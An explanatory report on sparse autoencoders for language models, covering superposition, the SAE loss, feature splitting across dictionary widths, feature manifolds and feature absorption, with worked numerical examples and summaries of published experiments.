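# Feature splitting and feature manifolds in sparse autoencoders for language models

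## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would a true feature basis be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. One part might respond to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how trained networks work. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4.

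The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on how many the researcher chooses to have before training. When that number is increased, one feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Some of the narrower features may be real distinctions in the model, some may be slices of a concept that fills a curve or surface (a feature manifold), and some may be accidents of training. Telling these cases apart matters because many researchers hoped that a model has one correct list of concepts and that a good enough SAE would find it.

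### Concepts as directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. The activation carries a lot of information about what the model is computing, but people can't interpret the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

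Most attempts to interpret a model's activations start from the linear representation hypothesis, on which each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. For example, if a vector of length 1 represents "this text is in French", the activation contains a large multiple of that vector when the text is strongly French and none of it when the text isn't French. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) separates the hypothesis into two ideas. An activation can be decomposed into features that someone can understand one at a time, and each feature is a direction. The features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text,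 but the activation must be a linear function of the features.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this down exactly. For them a feature is any function that assigns a number z to a text, so features exist whether or not any model uses them. An activation x represents m features linearly if

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ its strength on this text. That covers how the model stores features. Reading them back is a further claim: for each feature there must be a probe, a second vector whose dot product with x (multiply matching entries, then add up) comes close to zᵢ. The directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap, and both readings will still be perfect, provided the "cat" probe stands at right angles to the "happy" direction and the other way round. So the vector that detects a concept need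 not be the vector that stores it. An SAE has separate weights for the two jobs.

### Superposition

An activation with 2,304 entries has room for at most 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

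The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Their directions, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

| Features on, at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
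| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, its reading is exact. When two are on, each reads at half its strength, and when all three are on, they cancel and the activation looks the same as when none is on. The scheme is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is off most of the time and few are on at the same time.

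Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always on, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

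A large model could represent an enormous number of features. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active at once, linear probes can read m features from a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m. For a fixed k, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit. A trained model may use only a little of this capacity.

Not everybody accepts that superposition explains what researchers see. The main evidence for it was the polysemantic neuron, a single unit that responds to unrelated things, such as the one in an early image model that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes the worst of these cases to flaws in that model's architecture and to weak tools. Cammarata reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons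 in the model's last layer become easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, extend the argument to language models. If they are right, neurons can serve as the basic units for part of the model. But many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, which has no neurons of its own. Rotating it and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no special reason to treat its individual entries as the right units.

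### The network and its loss

An SAE tries to run superposition backwards. It gets the activations alone, and training has to find both the directions and the strengths. The number of directions, m, is the dictionary width. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, three lines define it:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

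loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset b from the activation, takes the dot product with a detecting vector eᵢ, and adds a bias cᵢ. ReLU then turns negative results into zero, so a negative bias acts as a threshold that the dot product must exceed. Each unit i is a latent, which is active when zᵢ is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of decoder directions dᵢ, each multiplied by zᵢ. The loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt activation to a penalty on the latents' total activity, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error.

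Suppose an SAE for the earlier triangle example has three latents, with A, B and C as both detecting vectors and decoder directions, and b = 0, every cᵢ = −0.1 and λ = 0.1. Its input is x = (2, 0.2), which is A at strength 2 plus a little of something else.

1. The dot products are 2, −0.83 and −1.17.
2. Adding the bias gives 1.9, −0.93 and −1.27, and ReLU leaves 1.9, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0).
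4. The error is (0.1, 0.2), or 0.05 when squared and summed. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, so the loss is 0.24.

The penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latents' activations. Researchers would rather limit L0, the number of active latents, which is 1 here. But L0 changes only in jumps, which gives training no useful gradient, so they penalize L1 instead.

With this substitute, the loss in the example is lowest at z₁ = 1.95, although A's true strength is 2, because weakening the latent slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Training could also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, so Bricken and colleagues hold the decoder directions at length 1.

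In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) remove the penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. With k = 1 and no bias, the autoencoder reconstructs the example as (2, 0), with an error of 0.04.

A stronger encoder could probably recover more from the activation. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak one partly because a stronger algorithm might recover things that the model itself cannot read, whereas their encoder is built much like the model's own layers.

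### Latents and features

A latent is a unit of the SAE. A feature, from here on, is something the language model represents. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, but this report separates them because everything later depends on whether latents match features.

The loss does not measure whether latents match the model's features. Suppose we add a fourth latent to the triangle, pointing along (0.5, 0.87), which is A + B. Whenever A and B occur together at equal strength, this latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly, with half the L1 penalty of the two correct latents. It therefore scores well on the loss, even though the model has no such feature. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could assign a latent to every possible direction and reconstruct everything without revealing any structure.

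How far this happens in practice is hard to check on a real model because its true features are unknown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common, and TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. So an SAE can recover the true features, but a decent reconstruction score is poor evidence that it has.

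Near-perfect reconstruction may not be enough to show that an SAE has found the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on synthetic data in which some features nest inside others. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The SAEs used about ten times as many active latents as the data called for, which makes reconstruction easier, so the result is weaker evidence about SAEs with a tight limit on active latents.

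The phrase "something the model represents" is also vague. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding model might use chemistry that nobody has worked out yet. They loosely settled on the third, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

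### Three claims about the list

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited width would return an idealized set of "true features", and that smaller SAEs give a coarser summary of it. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such a set, called a true feature basis here, would have to be unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). Any of these properties can fail while the others hold.

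Uniqueness means that there is only one such list. Any two perpendicular axes can describe every point on a flat sheet, and nothing about the sheet makes one pair better than another. The obvious test for SAEs is to train several, from different random starting points or on different text, and check whether they learn the same directions.

Sparsity gives some reason to expect a single best dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are exactly sparse sums of sufficiently distinct directions, and the inputs contain a wide enough range of combinations of those directions, then no other dictionary of the same width describes the activations as sparsely. A narrower one would need at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. The result depends heavily on these conditions, which a real model might satisfy only roughly.

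Completeness means that the list includes every feature the model uses. Leask and colleagues test it by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something.

To illustrate indivisibility, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every input, as can nine latents, one for each combination. With the nine, only one latent is active per input instead of two. The set of nine is complete, but its latents are divisible, since "blue square" can be split into "blue" and "square". To test whether a latent is divisible, one can try to write its decoder direction as a sum of a few other meaningful directions.

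*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, a dictionary whose latents match human concepts one to one, with no duplicates, gaps or unused latents and only a few active at a time. But it first fixes the concepts at a chosen level of detail, and a different dictionary could meet the same criteria at a finer level. The criteria therefore describe a good explanation but leave open whether the model has a basis of its own.

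People want a true feature basis because several tasks depend on it, the simplest of which is counting a model's concepts. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, a number they chose. That number would be evidence of how many concepts GPT-4 has only if there were a definite list of concepts for the SAE to approach.

Labelling a latent assumes that it represents a single, indivisible feature. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of how Anthropic inspected its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents with labels like "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". If a latent combines several features, or captures only part of one, its label misleads anyone who monitors the latent or turns it down to change the model's behaviour. The same problem affects circuits, the chains of features through which a model gets from input to output. A circuit diagram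 based on one dictionary may look quite different when based on a wider one, and without a true basis nobody can say which diagram shows the circuit the model actually uses.

The most ambitious use of a complete list of features is to show that nothing dangerous has escaped notice. Elhage and colleagues saw such a list as a way to catch "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, they hoped to show that every feature for deception stays out of certain circuits. They didn't expect to find a model with no such features, since any model that understands people will represent deception. Showing this for every feature requires a complete list, because a missing feature could be part of those circuits.

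## What happens to features when the dictionary gets larger?

Researchers choose the width of an SAE, so they can train SAEs of several widths on the same model and compare their latents. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small one-layer language model. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 neurons in the model's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. They kept the L1 penalty the same across the SAEs they compared. The latents formed clusters with related meanings and similar decoder directions. In wider SAEs, the clusters contained more latents with more specific meanings, which Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting.

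### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered roughly the same text, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

At a width of 4,096, one latent fires mainly on letters in base64 and another mainly on digits. They make nearly the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer would turn "89" into a single token, never into "8" followed by "9". A single-digit token therefore won't be followed by another digit. This regularity helps a model predict the next token even in a random string, so the model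 plausibly represents the difference between letters and digits.

The remaining latent seemed to follow no rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is the base64 encoding of six spaces in a row. Long runs of spaces are common in text and code but rare in compressed files, so the latent may have responded to base64 strings that encode ASCII text (plain letters, digits and punctuation).

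To check, Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated each latent most strongly. The result depends on where the groups of four characters begin, so they chose the substrings that gave the most readable characters. The top examples for this latent contained readable text, unlike any of those for the letter and digit latents. They checked only the strongest activations, and the latent may be less specific when it is weakly active. Still, the researchers had not been looking for this distinction, so it is harder to dismiss as a label they hoped to find.

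The three latents divide base64 by two different criteria. "Letter" and "digit" describe a token, while "encodes ASCII" describes the string around it, so a letter in a string that encodes ASCII fits two of the descriptions.

Splitting also leaves gaps in latents that look general. The main latent for Arabic script, also at a width of 4,096, did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different Arabic latent fired on exactly those examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar latent in another model, which is active almost only on apostrophes but is inactive on many of them. Someone who labelled it "apostrophe" would wrongly expect it to fire on them all.

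### Matching latents across widths

Each SAE trains from scratch, so nothing in the training records which narrow latents came from which broad one. Researchers have to work out the family relations afterwards. Bricken and colleagues did so by comparing when latents fire, using a measure called masked cosine similarity:

1. Take two latents and keep only the tokens on which one of them fires.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between their activations on those tokens. It is 1 if the activations are proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.
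3. Repeat with the tokens on which the other latent fires, and keep the larger result.

Suppose a broad latent fires at strength 1 on ten tokens, and a narrow one fires at strength 1 on two of those ten. Their similarity is 2 / (√10 × √2), or about 0.45, over the broad latent's tokens and 1 over the narrow latent's tokens. The final score is the larger of the two, 1, so a narrow latent can match a broad one that also fires in many other places.

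Bricken and colleagues linked two latents if the score was above about 0.4. They chose this threshold to make the graph small enough to read but rich enough to be interesting, so the number of "children" a latent has depends partly on that choice. A link also shows only that two latents fire together, which they would do even if one represented "physics" and the other "the word 'the' in physics".

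For example, an SAE with 512 latents has three for technical writing. One of them responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. Wider SAEs have separate latents for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different nouns, and for different subjects. The latent for "the" in machine learning text makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The one for abstract algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory for "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

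These predictions are evidence that the narrow latents reflect something in the model, because the SAE isn't trained on how the model uses its activations. But they don't show that each latent is a single feature, because a latent that added a feature for "the" to one for gravitation would probably make much the same words more likely.

The links also did not form a tree, in which every narrow latent would have exactly one parent. Bricken and colleagues found that latents both split and merge from one width to the next. Splitting would naturally produce a tree if it only divided concepts into subtypes. If many narrow latents are combinations, however, we would expect roughly the pattern they found, because a combination can have more than one parent. A latent for "the" in physics, for example, has two plausible parents, one for the word and one for the subject.

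### Single tokens and a hundred kinds of "the"

In the narrow SAEs, many latents each fired on a single token, apparently every time it occurred. One fired on the token " P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". Bricken and colleagues at first took these latents for bugs, because a model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without its MLP and would gain little from using MLP neurons for this.

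Bricken and colleagues' explanation is that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction, and that a narrow SAE merges them. Wider SAEs did contain a variety of " P" latents for different contexts, although they found these by hand and not with the similarity measure. In a control experiment, they shuffled the model's weights, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. That SAE also had many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span" and "file", so a latent of this kind can come from the text alone. Only its behavior at greater widths suggests that it reflects something the model has learned.

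In the most extreme case, one of the wider SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues hadn't expected this, and they described two codes the model might be using. In a compositional code, the model has one feature for "the" and another for physics, and uses both when "the" occurs in a physics text. In a local code, it has a single feature for "the" in physics.

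An SAE could make the model's code look local even if it isn't, since the L1 penalty usually favors one combined latent over two, as with A + B in the triangle example. But Bricken and colleagues thought that the model also uses a local code to some extent, because it allows sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, the effects of two separate features on the next token add up. A physics feature would therefore raise the probability of "oscillates" even after "the", where it makes no sense, while a dedicated feature for "the" in physics text could raise the probability of only the physics words that fit.

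That is a good reason for a model to have such features, but it isn't a measurement showing that this model has them. The argument is also weaker for a deeper model, where later layers could combine the two features before the prediction.

### Splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same pattern beyond one-layer models, in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, all with the same L1 coefficient. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, with closely related directions and more specific meanings.

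| Width | Latents that never fired in 10 million tokens | Live latents (approximate) | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The largest SAE is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but it has only about 12 times as many live latents because many of its latents are dead. In all three SAEs, roughly one in every million live latents represents San Francisco. That share would have fallen if the additional latents had gone mostly to new concepts. However, the researchers picked out this single example, and other concepts may split much less.

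Some of the additional latents represented something new. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest SAE. Templeton and colleagues also found that a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need an SAE with about a billion live latents to have that chance. The largest SAE was very detailed about San Francisco but had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

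Broad latents don't always disappear when narrow ones arrive. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the largest SAE were for

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself,
- the word "bridge" in several languages,
- phrases that contain "Golden Gate",
- "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

When the dictionary gets larger, a general latent for bridges may keep firing alongside more specific bridge latents. In other cases, it stops firing on inputs where a specific latent fires instead, which is called absorption.

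### Is there a right number of latents?

Before they had a name for splitting, Anthropic's researchers asked in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* how to choose a dictionary width that captures every feature without breaking a true feature into parts. They suggested measuring the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the activations of its latents. A wider dictionary takes more information to describe, but the activations take less if it makes them sparser. On synthetic data in 32 dimensions, the best trade-off between this total and the reconstruction error came when the dictionary's width exactly matched the true number of features. They thought the same pattern in a real model would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

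The pattern didn't appear when Bricken and colleagues tried the measure on their language model. Scores generally didn't match how sparse or interpretable the latents were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than a sparser one that people found easier to understand.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a similar disappointment with much simpler networks, handwritten-digit classifiers with only 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The researchers had hoped to find an "elbow", a dictionary width beyond which the reconstruction error stops falling quickly, but there wasn't one. To get a low error, they needed either about as many latents as images or many latents active on each image. The latents often looked interpretable, but they were templates for slightly different ways of drawing each digit, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these were features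 of the network or just clusters of similar images.

Bricken and colleagues gave two interpretations of splitting that would explain why the right number of latents is so hard to find. In the first, many of the idealized true features they conjectured are close together because they have similar effects. For example, a model may have several features for periods in different contexts, all of which predict a space followed by a capital letter. A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it learns one for the whole cluster. If this interpretation is right, choosing the wrong width does limited harm because it changes only the level of detail.

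The other reading is that some features are manifolds, whose values fill a curve or surface. For example, the possible orientations of a line in an image form a circle. A vision model could store the angle in two neurons, one for its sine and one for its cosine. In practice, according to the May 2023 update, researchers had found about ten neurons in one vision model that each responded to a range of angles. An SAE could treat a circle in a language model the same way, with each latent covering an arc. A wider SAE would divide the circle into shorter arcs, and this splitting would have no natural end. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that some manifolds have no unique description in terms of finitely many one-dimensional features. There may be no correct number of features for an SAE to find in that case.

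Both readings can be true of the same model, and they can be hard to tell apart even in principle. If several ordinary features tend to occur together in varying proportions, their mixtures also fill a continuous region. Both readings also predict the additional latents, narrower meanings and similar directions found in the experiments. They differ on whether splitting eventually stops. It did not clearly stop in any of these SAEs, but that is weak evidence for manifolds, since an SAE that has no latents for two-fifths of London's boroughs is presumably far from complete. Templeton and colleagues called feature manifolds "quite plausible" and doubted whether "all the features" was the right thing to look for.

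In either case, the narrow latents would correspond to something in the model, but Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that they may be a product of the SAE. Suppose the model has separate features for "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra, at nearly right angles to each other. A narrow SAE might use one latent for "the" plus mathematics, since the pair is common and one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. A wider SAE has room for latents that combine "the" and mathematics with either topology or algebra. These latents have similar directions because they all contain the direction for "the", and they become more specific as the SAE gets wider because it has room for rarer combinations. A small number of true features could therefore produce everything that Bricken and colleagues observed.

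For Bricken and colleagues, widening the SAE brings it closer to the true features, whereas for Till it may add more and more combinations of features, making the true ones harder to find. Till suggested testing whether the latent for "the" in mathematical text can be decomposed into a feature for "the" and a feature for mathematics.

Later work shows that splitting alone can't establish how a model represents a concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on data made up of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents gets a better combined score for error and sparsity than the best possible dictionary of two. Splitting can therefore lower the loss even when the data has no finer structure. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary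 learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so an SAE may split a concept even if the model has the general version.

### Four kinds of splitting

The explanations from 2023 and 2024 may each be correct for some latents but not others. Adding a simpler failure, in which the SAE learns the same feature repeatedly, gives four kinds of splitting.

| Kind | Example | What the language model would contain |
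|---|---|---|
| Subtypes of a concept | "Math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry" | A feature for each subtype, perhaps with a general one above them |
| Concept-in-context combinations | "The" becomes "the" in physics, "the" in topology and so on | Features for the word and the contexts, and possibly for some of the pairs |
| Pieces of a continuous feature | Several latents each cover part of a circle | One feature with more than one dimension |
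| Near-copies | Many latents fire on almost the same inputs | One feature, or possibly none |

The example of subtypes comes from *A is for Absorption*, the paper that named absorption. Bricken and colleagues had only a conjecture about continuous features in 2023. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) provided candidates, including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 small.

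An early case of near-copies appeared in a replication by Neel Nanda, which Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. More than half of the latents in Nanda's SAE each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these rare latents had the same detecting vector. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions differed, so they detected the same thing but added different vectors to the reconstruction. The shared detecting vector reappeared when Nanda retrained from a different random start, which suggests that it reflects something in the model, but Nanda couldn't work out what. When Nanda tried to train it away, a new cluster of rare latents formed that shared a different vector.

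Latents don't always fit a single row of the table. The base64 digit latent could be a subtype of base64, or it could combine a feature for base64 with a feature for digits. Shi and colleagues mention a harder case from GPT-2 small, in which a binary feature for a position in the sentence is spread over at least ten latents. These latents fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognizable meaning. They may combine the feature with contexts that nobody has identified. They fire on different inputs, so they aren't near-copies, and a binary feature has neither ten subtypes nor a curve to divide.

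The kind of splitting determines how many features a group of latents represents. If the eleven San Francisco latents are subtypes, Claude 3 Sonnet may have eleven features for the city. If they are combinations, it may have one San Francisco feature, plus features for food, streets or history that it also uses for other cities. If they are pieces of a continuous feature, it has one feature with several dimensions, and a wider SAE would split that feature into more than eleven parts.

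## Why does sparsity split a general concept into specific ones?

If a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", the first (the parent) is active whenever the second (the child) is, but not vice versa. An SAE can then lower its loss without losing accuracy by turning off the parent latent whenever the child is active. This is called absorption, and it can happen without a manifold or a shortage of latents.

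### One latent for the price of two

Suppose the parent's direction is p = (1, 0), the child's is c = (0, 1), and both features have strength 1. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly in two ways.

| Word | Activation | Latents for p and c | Latents for p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0, total 1 | 1 and 0, total 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1, total 2 | 0 and 1.41, total 1.41 |

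The combined direction is divided by √2 to keep its length at 1, so its latent must activate at 1.41 to reconstruct (1, 1). On "short", L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty falls by 29%. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so any sparsity penalty, however small, favors the combined latent.

The parent latent can fail to fire on "short" because an SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights. The latent's decoder direction is still p, a perfect match for "starts with S", but its encoder direction is p − c, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Someone who looked only at the decoder direction would not see this exception.

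There are also intermediate solutions, because for any δ between 0 and 1

p + c = (1 − δ)p + (c + δp)

At δ = 0 the two latents are separate, and at δ = 1 the parent latent is silent on the child's cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that the average L1 penalty for the pair is

P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

so the penalty falls steadily as δ grows, provided the child ever occurs. Their proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which makes absorption look cheaper than it would be in many SAEs. With the length fixed at 1, the total on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). That also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion holds.

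Chanin and colleagues checked this on synthetic activations with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. The parent was active on 25% of inputs and the other three features on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the parent, its latent absorbed the parent's direction, while the other two features' latents were unaffected. With decoder directions of length 1, full absorption reduces the average penalty for this pair only from 0.30 to 0.27, but that was enough to cause it.

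The features in this experiment were sparse and perfectly linear, and the SAE had the right number of latents for them. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out absorption, because it requires the inputs to contain a wide range of feature combinations, and in a strict hierarchy a child feature never occurs without its parent.

Real features are less regular, and absorption is often partial. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent fired on the child's cases at only 0.22 if the parent's true strength was 1, and not at all if it was 0.75. The child latent always adds the parent and child directions in the same ratio, so the parent latent adds just the amount of parent direction still missing. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. An absorbing latent adds some unwanted parent direction to those inputs, which increases the error, so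 the SAE absorbed less. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when the child was also present and at 1 when the parent occurred alone.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a variant of them too. If one latent can represent what would otherwise take two, the SAE can use another of its k active latents to reconstruct something else.

### From one exception to a full split

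When one child latent absorbs part of a parent latent's concept, the parent gains one exception. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that becomes "female name except Lily" once another latent specializes in "Lily". A wider SAE has room for latents for more names, and each can add an exception. If every common name has its own latent, the general latent rarely activates and may disappear. The paper illustrates this with an SAE that has separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

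*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the subtypes is "none of the others". In both absorption and ordinary splitting, the SAE replaces a parent and its children with categories that never occur together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) similarly describes a clean split as one in which the narrow latents fire on almost separate sets of inputs that together cover the broad latent's inputs. If the sets overlapped heavily, several latents would be active at once, which would increase the sparsity penalty.

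Sparsity can also push the other way, toward keeping the general latent and dropping the specific ones. Suppose k children of the same parent are active, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Giving each its own latent costs kλ in penalty. Using one latent for the whole family costs only λ, but adds an error of kα². The two costs are equal at

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

which is the threshold that *HiPACE* (2026) derives. For two children with α = 0.5, it is 0.5, and under any larger penalty the single general latent is cheaper. (The paper calls this outcome "absorption", although here the parent takes over the children.) So a sparsity penalty tends to merge concepts that differ only slightly and to divide those that differ a lot.

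### First letters in Gemma

To detect absorption in a real model, researchers need to know when the parent latent should fire. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word, and the model had to supply its first letter. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words, and tested it on the rest.

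For each letter, they searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose detecting vector was most similar to the probe's. Gemma Scope is an open collection from Google DeepMind that covers every layer of the model, and they used SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. One or two latents usually stood out for each letter. But no SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did, even though both used the same activations.

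In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a good detector for words that start with S and fires on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

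Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this S component. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from a latent that would normally be labelled "short".

Splits don't always leave such gaps. At layer 0, another SAE had one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Together they identified the letter much better than either did alone, and anyone who looked for them could find both. A measure of absorption has to leave out harmless cases like this one. Chanin and colleagues' measure works as follows:

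1. Find the main latents for a letter. A second or third latent joins the group if it improves the classification score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction has a small positive similarity to the probe's.
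5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate differed widely between letters but followed no obvious pattern across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Width probably matters because a wider SAE has more latents for single words, each of which can absorb a letter.

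Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) reduces absorption but makes latents fire on more of the wrong words. At a low L0, the letter latents missed many words that start with their letter but rarely fired on others. Raising L0 reduced the misses, but the latents then also fired on many words that start with other letters. The best compromise for the average letter was an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but for a rare letter like Z, the lowest L0 was best.

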